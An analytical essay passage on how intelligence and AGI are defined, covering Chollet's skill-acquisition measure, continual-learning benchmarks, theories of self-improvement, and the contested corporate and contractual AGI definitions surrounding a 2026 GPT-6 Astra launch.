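"Recursive learning" can refer to at least three abilities, which the example of a waiter illustrates. If he can master a new menu after his training has ended, he is capable of continued learning, although this alone doesn't change how well he learns. If his first menu takes ten hours to learn, his next seven and the one after that five, he is also learning how to learn. If he could rebuild the part of his brain that stores menus to make it work better, he would be redesigning himself.

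Much of the dispute over LLMs is about continued learning. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and those numbers stay fixed in ordinary use. A deployed model can still respond to what it reads in a conversation or in its own notes.

### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system good at any task they choose, even if it could never cope with a different one. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The paper also introduced ARC, the set of puzzles that ARC-AGI-3 descends from.

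For one task and one course of training, a system's score is

ω × θ × *G* / (*P* + *E*)

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is the value somebody places on reaching it. *P* is what the system knew at the start (its "priors"), *E* is the experience it needed, and *G* is how much the final test requires beyond what training covered. The full formula averages over the ways training might go and all the tasks in a chosen range.

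Chollet measures *P*, *E* and *G* against the shortest program that does the task well enough. *P* is the share of that program that the system already contains before training. *E* counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner. If a fast learner masters a course after ten of its hundred lessons, only those ten count as experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner who needs them.

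*G*, the "generalization difficulty", is high when the simplest rule that fits the training examples fails on later cases. Suppose a learner sees the answer "no" at −0.75 and "yes" at 0.15. The rule "yes above zero" fits both examples, but it fails if the answer at −0.1 turns out to be "yes". A program that stored both examples and copied the answer from the nearer one would be right. That program is longer than the simple rule, but it handles unexpected cases better.

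Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game. They start with the same knowledge (*P* = 0.1), *G* is 0.5 for both, and ω is 1. A 60% win rate counts as good enough, so θ is 0.6.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Experience needed to win 60% of games (*E*) | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| *P* + *E* | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Score | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.15 |
| Best win rate after unlimited practice | 65% | 90% |

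The slow learner ends up as much the better player, but by Chollet's measure the quick learner is four times as intelligent. (*E* can be more than 1 because a slow learner has to meet the same information repeatedly.)

The ranking depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark were winning 80% of games, the quick learner would score zero, because no amount of practice gets it that far. Chollet warns that efficiency can be compared only at a fixed level of skill, not between systems that end up at very different levels. Anyone using the measure therefore has to choose a pass mark that all the candidates can reach, which may leave out the skills that matter most.

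The measure does exclude Block's look-up machine. The machine has every reply on tape from the start, so *G* and its score are both practically zero, however well it talks. But an examiner has to know what the machine contained at the start, so the measure isn't purely behavioural. The measure also gives no credit for continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8, if that is the whole task, because the simplest rule that fits those numbers also produces the next one. Legg and Hutter had treated this kind of reasoning as typical of intelligence. Chollet deliberately gives it no weight, because he thinks a system can show intelligence only when the future differs from the past.

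Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine. It also needs a list of tasks, and he calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He chooses human tasks, and argues that people are specialists too. They are good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. For a fair comparison with machines, he proposes tests that assume only what humans seem to know from birth about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry.

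The formula also leaves out part of what people mean by learning how to learn. To keep it simple, Chollet has each system start every task with only its built-in knowledge, so nothing it learned in one task can help with the next. The waiter whose third menu took half as long as his first would get no credit for improving. Chollet says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning but doesn't work out how.

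In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Fast learning would then have much the same status as good conversation, which is evidence of intelligence but may not be part of it.

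### Speed of adaptation in place of AGI

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper co-written by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, takes Chollet's idea further and proposes replacing the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". This means a system that can learn to outdo humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. The paper would measure such a system by how fast it learns new skills.

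LeCun and his co-authors argue that humans are a poor model of generality. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who seems brilliant only compared with other people, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had objected to this line of argument, saying that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

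It also makes a practical argument. Testing what a system can do requires an ever-growing list of skills, while a definition based on learning lets an examiner measure how long the system takes to learn a new task. This is an advantage because the examiner can invent a few new tasks instead of testing every old one.

The definition changes what an examiner measures, but the examiner still has to decide which tasks to invent. Suppose one system learns a new language in a day but needs a year to learn to fold laundry, and another does the reverse. We can't say which learns faster overall until somebody decides how much each task matters. The definition refers to "any task humans can do", the same human standard that its proponents criticise in other definitions. For tasks humans can't do, it requires "utility". The proponents admit that they haven't defined utility or said how to judge which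 tasks are important, and they leave that debate to others.

As with Muehlhauser's definition, the result also depends on which resource the examiner counts. A program might play ten million games of a new card game against itself overnight, on thousands of computers, and reach a standard that takes a person thirty games over a month. The program learns in less time but needs far more games. Chollet notes that one could also count the computation, energy or risk involved in learning. Risk would matter most for a trainee surgeon, whose mistakes can harm patients.

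### Amnesia, slow chess players and the whole internet

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, and he might not recognize a researcher he had met many times. Yet he scored above average on an intelligence test and could hold a sensible conversation. His case suggests that intelligence does not require continued learning.

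Molaison's case shows that a person can lose most of their ability to learn anything lasting and remain intelligent. It doesn't show that someone could become intelligent without learning, because he had learned normally for 27 years before the operation. He could also still follow a new instruction for as long as he kept it in mind, and with practice he got better at skills such as drawing from a mirror image, even though he didn't remember practising. It would be much harder to decide whether someone who couldn't take in a new rule even for a minute was intelligent.

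David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, says that LLMs can't recall previous conversations, rather like people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He doesn't think such a deficit means that one lacks general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues, in their *Nature* comment, consider the objection that LLMs learn inefficiently because they need vast amounts of data, while children pick up concepts from a few examples. They answer that someone who takes ten years to master chess is just as good a player as someone who takes one. That is true, but the objection was about intelligence, and most people would think the one-year player had more talent. On Chollet's view, the two have the same skill, but the one-year player is more intelligent. The difference would show if both had to learn a new game.

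Other readers on Daily Nous disagreed about what the difference in data shows. Elisa Freschi thought the easiest explanation was that a baby recognises patterns, while an LLM learns through sheer quantity. Duffy asked whether needing more data makes the two processes incommensurable, and Joshua Harris answered that it was at least strong evidence that they are. But a large difference in efficiency can have a mundane cause. A person learning to read by candlelight may need far more hours than someone with a good lamp, even though both are learning in the same way.

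Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says in an interview with Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. He thinks such a system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would learn and reason better.

Chollet's formula only partly supports this complaint. Calling the internet "prior knowledge" instead of "experience" wouldn't raise an LLM's score, because the formula adds the two together. But the formula counts only information relevant to the task, so having millions of recipes and court judgments in its training data would barely lower a model's score for learning an unfamiliar card game. If the model learned the game from a few rounds, it could score highly on Chollet's measure, while Bach could still object to the resources used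 to build it. Bach's objection is strongest for tasks that the training data covered thoroughly, where good performance may take very little new learning.

### Do deployed systems learn from experience?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures learning by running each system twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once starting afresh on every problem. A rising or high score in a single run wouldn't show learning, because later questions may be easier or the system may do well from the start. The paper reports the difference between the two runs, called the "gain", as a share of the possible improvement. A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts afresh and 55 with its experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

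One of the benchmark's six domains is an unfamiliar database of product reviews with cryptic labels. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The system answers forty questions about the database and is rewarded more for using fewer searches. A good learner works out the labels early so that it needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, so the learner also has to notice which of its conclusions are out of date.

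In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, a gain of 25.4%, with the full record of its earlier work in its prompt. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a method that builds up a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Asawa and colleagues often saw models stick to a mistaken early conclusion despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The developers have since released stronger models.

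In a newer test, Epoch AI has models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. The models can keep notes, and only their last two games count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed roughly flat over as many as thirty games, far below an expert's 20 objectives out of 21. The models tried few different decks of cards. Even with a guide of advice from an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

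This changed within a few months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in one version of the test Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives when it had ten games than when it had two. Other leading models gained between 2 and 3. In July, the same differences had been negative or indistinguishable from zero. Total scores also rose, and since the release of GPT-6 Astra the leading models have, on average, beaten the median human player. But a model can raise its total just by playing its first game better, so the gain from practice is better evidence of learning.

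These results show that current models can learn from experience over a long task. A model keeps what it has learned in its notes and in summaries of earlier play, so how lasting the learning is depends on whether those count as part of the system. If they are deleted, the model starts again as a beginner, while a second model given a copy can start with everything the first one wrote down. People also rely on notes, but a person who lost a diary would still remember a good deal.

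The results aren't evidence that any model learned how to learn, either. Epoch AI observes that more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice. But the improvement between July and October came from newly trained models, so no single model became a better learner by playing. To test for learning to learn, researchers could give one system a series of unfamiliar games, let it keep its notes, and check whether it needed less practice for the fifth game than for the first.

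Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants learning to continue inside the system. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it needs constant updating. They have a commercial interest in this argument because they founded a company to build agents that keep learning. It is a good argument that a system that stops learning will become less useful, but it doesn't show that the system will become less intelligent, just as a doctor who stopped reading journals in 1990 would be badly out of date without being any less intelligent.

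### Self-improvement as a criterion

The statistician I. J. Good gave self-improvement its best-known role in the theory of AI. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He defined the machine by comparing it with people and derived self-improvement as a consequence.

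Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, also argues that a system needs considerable general intelligence before it can repeatedly improve itself in the full sense. He uses "seed AI" for a system designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself, but he denies that this is a way to get general intelligence from an unintelligent core. A weak AI would be as bad at understanding its own design as at understanding any other complicated thing, so at first it could improve only small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that its programmers supplied.

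Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a system designed from the start to improve itself. Its initial program includes a formal description of its hardware, its own code and its goal. While it works, it searches for a proof that some change to its code would serve the goal better, and it makes the change as soon as it finds such a proof. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another. *2006* (2007), a survey of the field's history and prospects, adds that the machine may rewrite or destroy the part of itself that searches for proofs.

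The user can choose any goal, though, and a Gödel machine whose goal was to sort lists quickly could rewrite all of its code and still only sort lists. So the ability to redesign oneself isn't sufficient for general intelligence. A Gödel machine also makes only changes it can prove are beneficial. In a messy environment, there might be many helpful changes but no proof that any of them would help, and the machine would keep running its original program.

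Humans show that self-redesign isn't necessary either. As Yudkowsky points out, people can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons. They can't observe how they form a memory or decide to form memories differently. He attributes this to evolution, which built most of the brain before anything existed that could have used such access. A definition that requires an intelligent system to be able to inspect and rebuild its own learning mechanism would therefore exclude every person, and so fail Wang's requirement that a definition fit a normal human being.

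People would meet a looser version of the requirement. A student who discovers that testing herself works better than rereading has improved how she learns, and so has a society that invents writing. But a chatbot that writes itself the instruction "check the units before answering" might also meet it. To distinguish these cases, we would have to measure how much each change improves later learning. Because that is a matter of degree, it wouldn't sharply separate intelligent systems from the rest.

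### AI systems as AI researchers

An AI system might also improve AI by doing research, as Good expected. *TasteVal*, the test of how well AI systems design experiments, covers part of this work. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI systems eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and limited each attempt to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. If the best human expert needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a result and the system needs 20, the system's "compute multiplier" is 2.

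Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled at a steady rate of once every 14.6 months. The models' speed at reaching a given standard has therefore improved much faster than the standard they finally reach. The card-game example also involves both efficiency and final skill, and a definition based on efficiency would make recent progress look much faster than one based on final skill.

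Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and the systems didn't have to decide which problems were worth working on. That judgement is harder to test because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers, and estimates that other human researchers would agree with those answers only 77% of the time.

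Opus 5.5 didn't improve itself in these experiments, and its parameters didn't change. If its developer used such research to train a better model, Opus 5.5 would have helped to make its successor. That counts as self-improvement only if the two models, perhaps together with the company that trains them, are a single system. A university could be a self-improving system in the same sense if each generation of its researchers trained a better one, even if nobody there redesigned a brain.

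## Who settles what the terms mean in practice?

Most people encounter the term "AGI" in company announcements, not in researchers' debates about whether intelligence requires planning or learning. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition of AGI, a test for it or a pass mark.

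### The claims of September 2026

Brockman's claim was more guarded than his closing line. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) left out these qualifications and reported that OpenAI's president considered Astra to be AGI.

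In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about how people will use the term "AGI", and it could come true even if they all meant different things by it.

In an article about why the stock market took no notice, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Huang wrote that Astra had reached AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Fortune (2026) had covered a similar claim by Huang in March, around the time he appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. TechSpot (2026) remarked that both times he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips. A seller's claim can still be true, but Huang gave no way to check his. Within hours, the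 cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", in a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

The AGI Society, which runs the yearly AGI conference, tried to supply the missing standard. On 10 September it published a comparison of Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed, noting that none of them is generally accepted. Its table lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from OpenAI's earlier models, for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, a test of whether a machine can originate something its designers can't explain from how they designed it. Astra had not been directly evaluated on other abilities that the researchers had listed.

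Astra might pass a test that nobody has given it, so a gap in such a table doesn't count as a failure. But another model's results are weak evidence for filling the gap, even when both models come from the same company. GPT-4.5's success in the San Diego experiments depended heavily on its prompt, so it is a poor guide to how Astra would do.

The scores Astra did have varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Readers would need a definition of AGI to decide which of these scores matter, and the scores don't provide one.

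The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of Brockman and Huang's statements about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof still faced independent scrutiny when the Society published its comparison. Even if correct, it would be evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, whereas Brockman and Huang's claims were about Astra.

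Specialists who rejected the claims often had a stricter definition in mind. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that Astra has matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If AGI means matching people at everything, one such failure refutes the claim. Brockman had never said that Astra matched people at everything, so he and Walsh could agree on which tasks Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

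Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also denies that Astra has achieved AGI, but on the grounds that there is no stable definition to measure it against. That is a reason to withhold a verdict, because it counts equally against confidently saying that Astra has achieved AGI and confidently saying that it has not.

### Definitions with money or authority behind them

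Most definitions of AGI can be ignored without consequence, but a few have had money, law or an influential person behind them. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that whoever sets the working definition also determines when people can say that AGI has arrived, and that this can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may change it.

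| Source of the definition | What has to be true | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft (2023, as reported) | OpenAI's systems are able to earn its early investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion | OpenAI |
| The revised agreement (October 2025) | The announcement gave no definition | OpenAI declares AGI, and an independent panel of experts verifies it |
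| Demis Hassabis | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Nobody in particular |
| Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" | A system can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Nobody in particular |
| US executive order (September 2026) | Any AI counts as "Super Intelligence" | The US president |

In its charter, OpenAI commits to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The definition of AGI therefore affects when OpenAI would have to keep this demanding promise, and OpenAI itself judges whether anyone has met that definition.

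Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A nanny is paid to look after a child, but a parent who does the same work at home is not. If a country began to pay parents, more work would count as economically valuable and the threshold for AGI would move, even though no machine had changed.

The charter at least indicates what kind of evidence would be relevant. OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials for Astra, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out. The omission suggests that nobody at OpenAI was trying to establish that Astra met the charter's definition, though it doesn't show that Astra would have done badly on the test.

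The definition of AGI with the most money behind it was in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. A phrase like "most economically valuable work" is too vague for two companies to safely base a partnership on. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set a firmer threshold, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, roughly $100 billion.

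The profit threshold does not work as a definition of intelligence, since a mediocre system with enough customers might meet it and a brilliant one with few customers might not. It makes sense as a contract term because it protected investors, who wanted to be sure of their returns before their rights lapsed. But it still left room for argument, because it depended on what the systems were *able* to earn. OpenAI could have claimed that a new model had that ability long before the money came in.

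That possibility mattered because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that this gave it a possible lever for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration it made. A good deal still depended on the panel's answer:

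- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering its models to programmers through the Azure cloud service, until AGI.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- **Research secrets.** Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

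But Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves would now last until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would cover models built after AGI. A ruling that AGI had been reached would have been expensive for Microsoft, but it would no longer have ended the company's access to the technology.

The arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, that Microsoft's licence would continue until 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the AGI clause, since no payment now depends on whether anyone has built AGI.

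OpenAI also began to use the term less. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, counted 12 mentions of AGI in the 2018 charter and two in the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026. According to Euronews (2026), the new principles emphasise giving everyone access to AI and preventing it from concentrating power in a few hands. Information Age reports that Altman has since called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

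Brockman therefore welcomed the AGI era four months after the term had stopped having financial consequences. While the panel existed, a formal declaration of AGI would have led to an outside examination, with Microsoft's revenue at stake. By September, nobody was responsible for checking such a claim, so he could speak more freely.

Hassabis and Legg, who founded DeepMind together, have no contract backing their definitions, but investors and governments listen to both of them. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any physicist of 1911 could have passed that test, so it compares the machine with one of the best scientists in history. Legg's "Minimal AGI" requires only what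 people can typically do, and Digg reported in November that he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In 2027 the two men could agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, unless Legg called it only "Minimal AGI".

A government can order its officials to use a new word for a technology without changing the technology's legal definition. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, but the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the order left the legal definition of AI as it was. An agency could therefore call a spam filter "Super Intelligence", while Genewein and colleagues, in their Google DeepMind report, reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform tens of thousands of experts working together. Companies' legal duties still follow from the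 old definition, so the new name doesn't make a spam filter subject to any new rules.

### A boundary that moves in both directions

People have often stopped calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it. Turing explained why in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, when almost no such machines existed. He observed that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are hardly tempted to call it intelligent. In a BBC discussion in 1952, he added that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out, they regard the process as unimaginative donkey-work. He said one might then be tempted to define thinking as whatever mental processes we don't understand.

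Marvin Minsky accepted something close to that definition. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he used "intelligence" as a name for whichever of our problem-solving processes we don't yet understand, and compared it to the unexplored regions of Africa, which disappear as soon as somebody explores them. He thought it right for the meaning to keep changing as psychology advanced.

Both remarks describe people's habits well, but Minsky's version makes a poor functional definition. By that definition, people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain, even though people would still write novels and repair boilers. A functional definition depends on what a system does, and explaining how the system works doesn't change that.

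Nobody can explain in detail how an LLM produces a particular answer, so on Turing's account people should be strongly tempted to call LLMs intelligent. But they often lose that temptation when told that LLMs are trained to predict the next word, even though this description, while accurate, explains very little about how a model solves a geometry problem.

It can be legitimate to stop treating a task as a test of intelligence after a machine passes it. People who gave up chess as a test had learned something from the machines. To tell such a correction from an excuse, it helps to know whether the critic published the new standard before the machine met the old one, and whether ordinary people would meet the new one.

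Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition in the Hendrycks exam, which is based on a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with ten requirements from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI. In that bet, made at the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that success at eight or more of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. This was long before Astra and before the Hendrycks exam, so Marcus hadn't invented a new standard to exclude Astra, but he did choose the harder of his two published standards. Forrester has a stronger complaint that most people would fail several of the ten tasks, if it describes them fairly.

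Marcus (2026) had been more generous on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called the system impressive and was pleased that it built explicit models of the games it played, an approach he had recommended for years. He wanted to know how robust that ability was, and he expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. People can check that prediction without agreeing on what AGI means.

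Leading AI companies now also put pressure on the definition. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the line between machines and humans after every advance to keep them apart, but that these companies have lately been trying to erase it. The prospect of AGI has steered enormous investment, and a company that can say AGI has arrived can show a result for that money. This pressure can shift a standard just as pressure from sceptics can. OpenAI began with a definition based on most economically valuable work, but eight years later its president was describing AGI as a spiritual concept, a much easier standard to meet.

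Meanwhile, "AGI" has come to mean something more demanding to many other people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that people who say "AGI" nowadays often mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He calls the human level "an arbitrary point", so even an exact match with people would have no special importance for him.

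### Empty, contested or blurred

In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) argue that "AGI" is a vague term with no real content, and that its definitions mostly serve the finances of the people trying to build it or the mystique of a fringe ideology. They mention that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta admitted he had no pithy definition, and they contrast most definitions, which are loose, with the precise figure of $100 billion in the Microsoft agreement. In their view, talk of AGI helps executives attract public money, avoid accountability and resist regulation. For example, they say that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, excused the emissions of AI systems by suggesting that AGI would solve climate change.

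The history of the Microsoft clause supports part of this. No discovery about intelligence prompted the companies' changes to it. They made the definition exact when they needed to divide money, changed who would judge whether it had been met when one of them distrusted the other, and dropped the clause when it became inconvenient.

But a word can still mean something when companies have a stake in how people use it. "Chocolate" does, even though food companies lobby over what may count as chocolate. Hanna and Bender also describe AGI talk as a way of making a program that is proficient at one thing, such as predicting words, look fit for important social work. "Proficient at one thing" was already a doubtful description in 2025, and it fits Astra badly. At the launch, OpenAI described Astra laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and filling in a draft tax return.

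If the term were empty, a person's financial stake should predict their verdict better than any feature of the machine does. One could test this by giving people with no stake descriptions of several systems, with the names removed. If the term were empty, they would agree no more often than chance. But they would surely agree about a pocket calculator, and probably about a machine that could do every job better than anyone, so the term has some content. Their agreement about Astra is much less certain.

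In interviews between 2011 and 2013, before OpenAI, the Microsoft contract or Astra existed, the AI researchers Pat Hayes, William Uther and Alan Bundy rejected "human-level" as ill-defined. Commercial interests can explain why companies prefer one vague term to another and when they use it, but these researchers had already noticed the vagueness.

Aguilera Briones offers a different explanation, taken from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who introduced the idea of essentially contested concepts in 1956. These are usually terms of praise, and people dispute their proper use permanently and for good reasons. "Democracy" is a standard example. One person thinks it is mainly about being able to vote a government out, and another that it is mainly about everyone having an equal say. They may agree about how a country is run and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because each cares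 more about a different part of the ideal.

Intelligence resembles this in several ways. Calling somebody intelligent is usually praise, the concept has many parts, and rival definitions emphasise different parts. Chollet values learning quickly, for example, while Hendrycks and his co-authors value breadth. On this view, more evidence about machines won't end the dispute, because the two sides don't disagree about the evidence.

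Gallie also required the rivals to accept a common exemplar, an original case from which they all take the concept. The paper leaves open whether AGI has one. The obvious candidate is the human mind, and *A Definition of AGI* treats it as the exemplar. But LeCun and his co-authors deny that humans are general at all, so they, at least, don't accept it. The term also didn't start as praise. Gubrud, who used it first, cared whether machines could take over people's work, which can be judged without admiring the machines.

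Aguilera Briones tried the theory on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper groups definitions by what they count as an achievement and asks which groups would certify the claim:

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Position on a scale of capabilities | Not certified |
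| Profile of mental abilities | Not certified |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not certified |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided, for lack of evidence about jobs |
| Nothing (the position that AGI is not a useful yes-or-no category) | No verdict given |

One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the table shows how such disagreements can arise but not how common they are. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on Chollet's ARC puzzles solved 24% of a private set that people find easy. By November 2026, several models had nearly perfect scores on the puzzles' successor, ARC-AGI-3. Repeating the exercise now might well change the verdict on learning new skills.

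A change like that would favour the third diagnosis, which comes from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. He compares AGI to the Bay Area as a destination for someone driving there from far away. "The Bay Area" is a good enough answer at the start of the drive, but close to San Francisco the driver needs a more specific one to choose between bridges. Differences that didn't matter before begin to matter, though the name hasn't become meaningless and nobody needs to have been dishonest in using it.

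Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Minsky's confident 1970 forecast that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". When no machine could do any of these, it hardly mattered that they were five different abilities. Now a machine can discuss Shakespeare at length but would need a capable robot to grease a car, so somebody has to decide whether greasing a car is essential to human-level intelligence.

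Brockman's recollection fits this account. He told Stratechery that OpenAI at first imagined AGI as a moment everyone would recognise, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He has reason to prefer a vague threshold to one his product might fail, but people with no product to sell also found the definitions harder to apply as the machines improved.

The interviews with Hayes, Uther and Bundy are the best evidence against Irving. All three found "human-level" ill-defined when machines were nowhere near it, so the term was unclear to them even from a distance. The survey by Grace and colleagues is also evidence against him. Its dates for all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, which is a large gap if both describe the same goal, though respondents may have misunderstood one of the questions. Irving's defenders could answer that a rough idea of the goal is enough to start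 working towards it. Researchers in 2011 could tell that a system that learned many tasks was closer to the goal than a better chess program, even if none of them could have defined the goal exactly.

The two explanations make different predictions about the next few years. If Irving is right, the disputed region is fairly narrow, and the argument should fade once machines have passed every seriously proposed standard, just as nobody disputes that a driver in the middle of San Francisco has reached the Bay Area. If Aguilera Briones is right, people should keep disagreeing even then, and keep finding new abilities that they value and machines lack. If critics who had written down their standards in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did, saw a machine meet those standards and still refused to call it AGI, that would be fairly convincing evidence for Aguilera Briones.

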